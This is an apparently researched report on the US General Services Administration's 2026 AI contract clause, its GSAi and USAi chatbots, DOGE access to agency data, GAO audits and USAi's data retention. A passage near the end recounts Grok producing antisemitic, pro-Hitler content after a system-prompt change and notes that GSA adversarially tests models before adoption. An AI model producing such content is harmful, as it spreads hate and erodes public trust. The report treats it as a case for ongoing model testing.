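GSA issued the clause at the end of September 2026 as a class deviation, a standing exception to its own purchasing regulation, so the clause could take effect before GSA completed a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it immediately and had to use it from October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (the law firm Wiley, 2026) describe the main changes.

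| Objection | GSA's response in the issued clause |
|---|---|
| Duties reach developers that never see government data | Only subcontractors that handle government data have to comply |
| Contractors can't control other companies' models | The main contractor stays responsible and must use "best efforts" in vetting subcontractors |
| Foreign-control rules would shut out open models | Contractors need not pass these rules on for fully open models or open-source components |
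| "Unbiased AI principles" are vague | GSA cut most of the language; companies must use "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective |
| Companies could face large removal costs | The most a company can owe is 25% of the value of the affected order |
| The line around protected government data is unclear | GSA added a definition of "government usage context" |

The new definition covers records that exist because the government used a model and that reveal how the government works or what it is doing out of public view. A log of many harmless questions could qualify if, taken together, they showed an agency's priorities. The definition is the clearest case of GSA adopting an outsider's idea, because Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, had proposed a very similar test at GSA's listening session in July.

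GSA also decided that the clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, agent or other tool in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It doesn't apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally. The clause could therefore cover a future version of the maintenance chatbot even if GSA didn't ask for the chatbot, but only if a contracting officer considers it a material feature of the software.

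The clause became stricter in one respect. The June draft let the government suspend a model until the company fixed the problem, whereas the issued clause lets it suspend a model at any time.

### What critics still dispute

Will (2026) collected mostly favorable reactions in *'Hallelujah'*. The title comes from Tillipman's response to the cuts to the "unbiased AI principles". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expected the shorter version to do much less harm.

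Parts of the bias language remain. Companies must still hand over documents about the principles on request, although the clause no longer lists them. The government also keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said could mean very different things to different people. McSherry supports testing for bias but fears that officials could use the phrase to reject companies whose models produce content they dislike. Anex-Ries also thought officials had some room to put political pressure on vendors. GSA can't remove the requirement altogether, because the president's order still binds it.

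The treatment of open-weight models is also unsettled. To qualify for the fully open model exception from the foreign-control rules, a developer must release a model's training data and code as well as its weights. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, said several parts of the clause could still discourage companies from selling to the government.

GSA plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment but has not said when. The clause stays in force until then unless GSA withdraws it. GSA said it did not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison with the earlier draft, so outsiders have to work out which of their comments it accepted.

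## Objections to GSA's chatbots, vendor deals and data access since 2025

Companies and advocacy groups could dispute GSA's contract clause line by line because GSA published its drafts. Outsiders have had much less information about GSA's chatbots and its handling of data, and most of it comes from leaks, GSA's own documents and audits of other agencies.

### A chatbot released during job cuts

GSA released GSAi, its internal chatbot, in stages. About 150 employees tried it in a February 2025 pilot, and about 1,500 had access by March 10, according to *Elon Musk’s DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025), which drew on reporting by WIRED. GSA launched the tool more widely later that month.

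GSA released the chatbot while it was cutting jobs. In February it had suddenly dismissed more than 1,000 employees. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, also closed 18F, a GSA technology unit of 90 to 100 people. Nolan suggested that the chatbot could help justify the firings by making the remaining staff more productive, but offered no evidence that this was the motive.

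WIRED's sources said the chatbot had been in the works for months and that DOGE had greatly sped up its release. DOGE was only seven weeks old at the time, so the project probably predated it. In its launch announcement, GSA did not mention DOGE and attributed the project to staff feedback and to worries that commercial AI tools might not meet the government's security and privacy requirements. Both accounts could be true, since GSA explained why it built the tool and WIRED's sources described how fast it came out.

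In an internal memo, GSA suggested that staff use the chatbot to draft emails, summarize text and write code, but told them not to enter personal information or anything nonpublic, including internal emails and work products. This reduced the risk of a leak but also prevented staff from using the chatbot for much of their ordinary office work. One employee told WIRED that it was "about as good as an intern". In its announcement, GSA called the tool early-stage and asked staff for feedback. That is a reasonable response to complaints about quality, but it doesn't address whether GSA had enough people to run the tool safely.

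In its October assessment of the main problems facing the agency, the GSA Office of Inspector General (2025) found that GSA cut staff widely before it had effective reorganization plans. GSA's IT office lost 40% of its staff, and the Technology Transformation Services lost 67%. According to GSA, both groups helped build USAi, the platform that grew out of GSAi.

The losses had already slowed security work elsewhere in the agency. In August 2024, the inspector general had told GSA to strengthen the security of its robotic process automation, software that carries out routine office tasks. GSA later asked for another year to finish the fixes because it had lost so many people. The delay supports the concern that GSA was adding AI tools while losing the staff who secure its systems, though it is not evidence of a flaw in GSAi.

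In March 2025, GSA told staff to keep all controlled unclassified information out of its GSAi chatbot. This information is sensitive but not secret, and includes details of federal buildings and legal and financial records. The inspector general reported that GSAi could process it by October 2025.

### How much staff used it

GSA evaluated the chatbot's first five weeks, from March 21 to April 25, 2025, using the tool's logs, a survey and six interviews. In that time 3,959 employees, or 35% of the staff, used it at least once. The staff total excludes 1,661 people who had accepted an offer to resign. Counting them would lower the share to about 30%.

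The median user of the chatbot entered six prompts, and only about 2% of employees, or roughly 230 people, used it daily. With so little use, the chatbot could not have made up for many lost jobs, although the trial lasted only five weeks.

The survey results are more favorable than the logs because keen users were more likely to respond. Daily users made up 14% of the 281 respondents. Even among these respondents, a third named inaccurate content as a barrier to using the chatbot more, and a third named poor quality. About half said it did not fit into their existing work. Users most often named saving time as the benefit, but GSA did not measure how much time anyone saved.

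The survey is also somewhat relevant to the charge of haste. Respondents who avoided AI most wanted to know what they were allowed to do with the chatbot, and many occasional and weekly users asked for the same. GSA ran the survey in May and early June, so some staff were still unsure of the rules more than six weeks after the launch. The evaluators recommended that GSA keep clarifying the rules. They did not set out to check whether anyone had entered forbidden information.

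### What DOGE staff could reach

President Trump's order creating DOGE required agency heads to give it full and prompt access to all unclassified records and IT systems. This included GSA's, but the order doesn't show which GSA systems DOGE staff actually opened. By the end of September 2026, GAO had published three audits of DOGE's access to data, none of which examined GSA's own systems.

GAO found in an audit of Treasury Department payment systems that a DOGE employee at Treasury had sent unencrypted data on foreign aid payments to two DOGE associates at GSA, Government Executive (2026) reported. Treasury was slow to notice, partly because its monitoring tools did not check for information going to other government agencies. Treasury failed to protect its data, but this is not evidence that the recipients misused it. GAO made six recommendations to the Treasury bureau responsible, which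 had carried out none of them by September 2026.

Two GSA employees also served as the DOGE team at the National Labor Relations Board, according to GAO. The team asked for access to personnel systems, but GAO found no evidence that its members had entered any of them between April 16 and July 25, 2025.

In a more serious allegation, a member of the board's IT staff told Congress that DOGE team members had arrived in March 2025, unlawfully entered the board's case systems and allowed possible foreign actors to steal data. GAO's audit covered only a later period, so it neither supports nor refutes this account. The board's inspector general is investigating.

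DOGE's plans for AI at GSA are less well documented. Nolan repeated an earlier report that DOGE hoped to use GSAi to analyze contracts and procurement data, but the report does not establish that DOGE staff ever did so. Such an analysis might reveal that agencies were paying different prices for the same product. It would also involve sensitive bid information held by GSA, which could help one company undercut another if it leaked.

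### GAO's audit of DOGE at six agencies

GAO's broadest audit of DOGE's data practices, *DOGE* (2026), did not include GSA. It covered the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Education Department, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Small Business Administration and Veterans Affairs. The auditors spent eighteen months examining which systems the DOGE teams could use and whether anyone had enforced the security rules.

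The agencies gave few complete answers. CFPB, Education, NOAA and the SEC reported that their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems in all, some containing personal information. GAO could not determine whether team members could view or change that information. SBA and VA did not respond to questions about access or security controls, and NOAA did not respond to those about security controls.

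The evidence the agencies did provide was incomplete. According to GAO, CFPB documented a privacy briefing for six team members and completed security training for four, but sent no proof for the others. Education supplied signed security rules for five of its six team members and ignored repeated requests for the sixth member's.

Some agencies disputed GAO's right to their records. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that Democrats had requested the audit, and that NOAA's general counsel doubted GAO could audit the agency at the request of a ranking member, the senior member of a committee's minority party. CFPB, Education and the SEC cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. GAO replied that none of these reasons reduced its legal right to the records, and that it had routinely obtained and protected similar information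 in earlier cybersecurity audits.

The resistance extended beyond these six agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services declined to provide screenshots and a walk-through meeting that GAO wanted as a check on its account of DOGE's access, according to the Daily Herald's *Agencies won’t hand over records for an investigation*. In April 2026 the White House sent agencies a directive that transparency experts said could reduce their use of GAO's recommendations. This could affect GSA, which has several open GAO recommendations on AI.

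GSA cooperated with GAO's review of AI purchasing, and none of this is evidence that it obstructed GAO. But GAO has not tested how GSA supervised DOGE staff on GSA's own systems, and little can be inferred about that from GSA's cooperation on purchasing.

### Legislators' demands

After GAO's Treasury audit, Democratic Representative Richard Neal said GAO had "confirmed our worst fears" and urged the department to carry out all six recommendations. The Treasury bureau agreed with three and took no position on the rest.

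Representative Bobby Scott wrote to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. in May 2026 to demand that the health department cooperate with GAO. A spokeswoman said the department had been responsive and had supplied several sets of documents since the previous summer. GAO still lacked the items it needed to confirm the information in those documents.

Senator Gary Peters published a report on DOGE in September 2025. He called its access to Americans' personal information "unchecked" and concluded that DOGE was probably breaking federal privacy and security laws. A year later he told FedScoop that the public still deserved a full accounting of whether the administration had followed those laws.

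All three were the senior Democrats on their committees and could not normally issue subpoenas, which is one reason they relied on GAO.

### What USAi records about its users

USAi creates a different kind of data risk, because it stores what employees type. GSA set out its rules in a June 2026 privacy assessment of its own staff's use of the platform. GSA (2026) lists these main types of data:

| Data | How long GSA keeps it | Purpose |
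|---|---|---|
| Full prompts and answers | 30 days | Fixing faults, monitoring security |
| Redacted prompts and answers | No period given | Analyzing use, improving the product |
| Names, work emails, roles and access records | As long as GSA's rules for IT records require | Signing users in, controlling and auditing access |

The companies whose models answer the prompts also receive the text, but GSA says its contracts bar them from training models on government data. The 30-day limit protects the full text, but redacted copies could last much longer, and their safety depends on how well GSA removes identifying details.

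GSA says USAi is "not deployed as an employee surveillance tool", but its administrators can produce reports on how much and how often a named person uses it. GSA promises to use these reports only for security, support and administration. The system itself would allow closer monitoring, so employees have to trust GSA's policy.

The assessment's claim that USAi needs no Privacy Act notice is also open to question. The Act requires an agency to publish a notice about any system from which it retrieves records by name or another personal identifier. GSA says it does not "regularly" retrieve information from USAi this way, but that is hard to judge because the assessment gives no figure for how often GSA runs its reports on individuals.

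GSA has relaxed its earlier ban on personal information. Its AI oversight committee has approved general uses such as drafting letters and summarizing documents, which GSA accepts may include names and email addresses. GSA relies on training, on-screen warnings and access limits to prevent people from entering more personal information than they need. These precautions are sensible, but three GSA officials, including the system's owner, signed the assessment describing them, so it is a set of commitments rather than an independent test.

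Other agencies have a separate concern about whether GSA can watch their staff. David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, said in September 2025 that each agency receives its own copy of USAi and that GSA can't access the usage data of another agency's staff, according to FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025). The 2026 assessment lists GSA's IT office, as the platform's provider, among the recipients of prompts and answers. This doesn't contradict Shive, because the assessment covers only GSA's own staff, but another agency would be wise to get his assurance in writing.

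### Grok and the testing of models

In 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler content after an apparent change to its system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's answers. xAI later removed the new text, which had instructed Grok to "not shy away" from certain claims. In September 2025, FedScoop reported that Grok had appeared to be under consideration for a major GSA deal but was still under review. Musk had been the public face of DOGE until he left the government earlier that year, which made it more important that GSA judge the product on its merits.

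GSA responds to worries about harmful models by testing them. Before adding a model to USAi, GSA evaluates its safety, including whether it produces hate speech, and how well it answers questions. Testers also try to make it fail. USAi then shows agencies which models have the highest and lowest bias scores. Shive said users have an "obligation" not to blindly trust what companies sell.

The Grok episode shows a weakness of testing a model only once. A company can change a chatbot's instructions overnight, so a model that passed one month may behave differently the next. GAO found that GSA tests models repeatedly, which gives it some protection. A change to xAI's public chatbot also might not reach a version the company supplies to the government. GSA would still need to know when a vendor changes a model or its instructions.

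### The inspector general's work on AI

GSA's inspector general has warned about AI but has not made it a priority for audits. The office's October 2025 assessment listed ten major challenges facing GSA and discussed AI only in a short passage under cybersecurity. The office said GSA's AI work had "increased dramatically" under orders to adopt the technology quickly, and that GSA would have to avoid creating new weaknesses that attackers could exploit. It reported no breach of GSAi.

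In April 2025 the office alerted GSA that every user of the agency's Google Drive, including contractors, could open sensitive files, such as blueprints of a high-profile federal building and a vendor's bank details. The office followed with a full report, *Controlled Unclassified Information in GSA's Google Drive Was Improperly Exposed*, in October 2026.

The inspector general did not blame AI for the exposure, but GSA has since turned on Google's Gemini assistant across its Google software, including Drive. If Gemini can search every file a user can open, it could make a document that was shared too widely much easier to find. Fixing the file permissions would help more than any restriction on the chatbot.

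An older case is relevant to how far agencies should rely on GSA's assurances about a shared service. In March 2023 the inspector general reported that GSA had misled agencies by claiming that Login.gov met a federal standard requiring a physical or biometric comparison, such as matching a face to a photo. Login.gov had never included one. Partly in response to this finding, GSA began a pilot of face matching in May 2024 to meet the standard, and gave users the option of going to a post office instead. GSA now classifies the face-matching system as high-impact AI.

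GSA does not always finish the corrections it promises after audits. In fiscal year 2025, the inspector general reviewed GSA's follow-up on four earlier audits and found the work incomplete for two. Neither audit concerned AI, but the result is a reason to check whether GSA keeps the commitments in its privacy assessment.

The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Year 2026 Audit Plan* includes an audit of OneGov but none of GSAi or USAi. The auditors planned to examine whether GSA had set measurable targets for OneGov and whether it calculated the program's reported savings accurately, which GAO had not checked. The office's *Audit Reports* page listed ten documents between August 27 and November 10, 2026, but none was the OneGov audit or a review of either chatbot.
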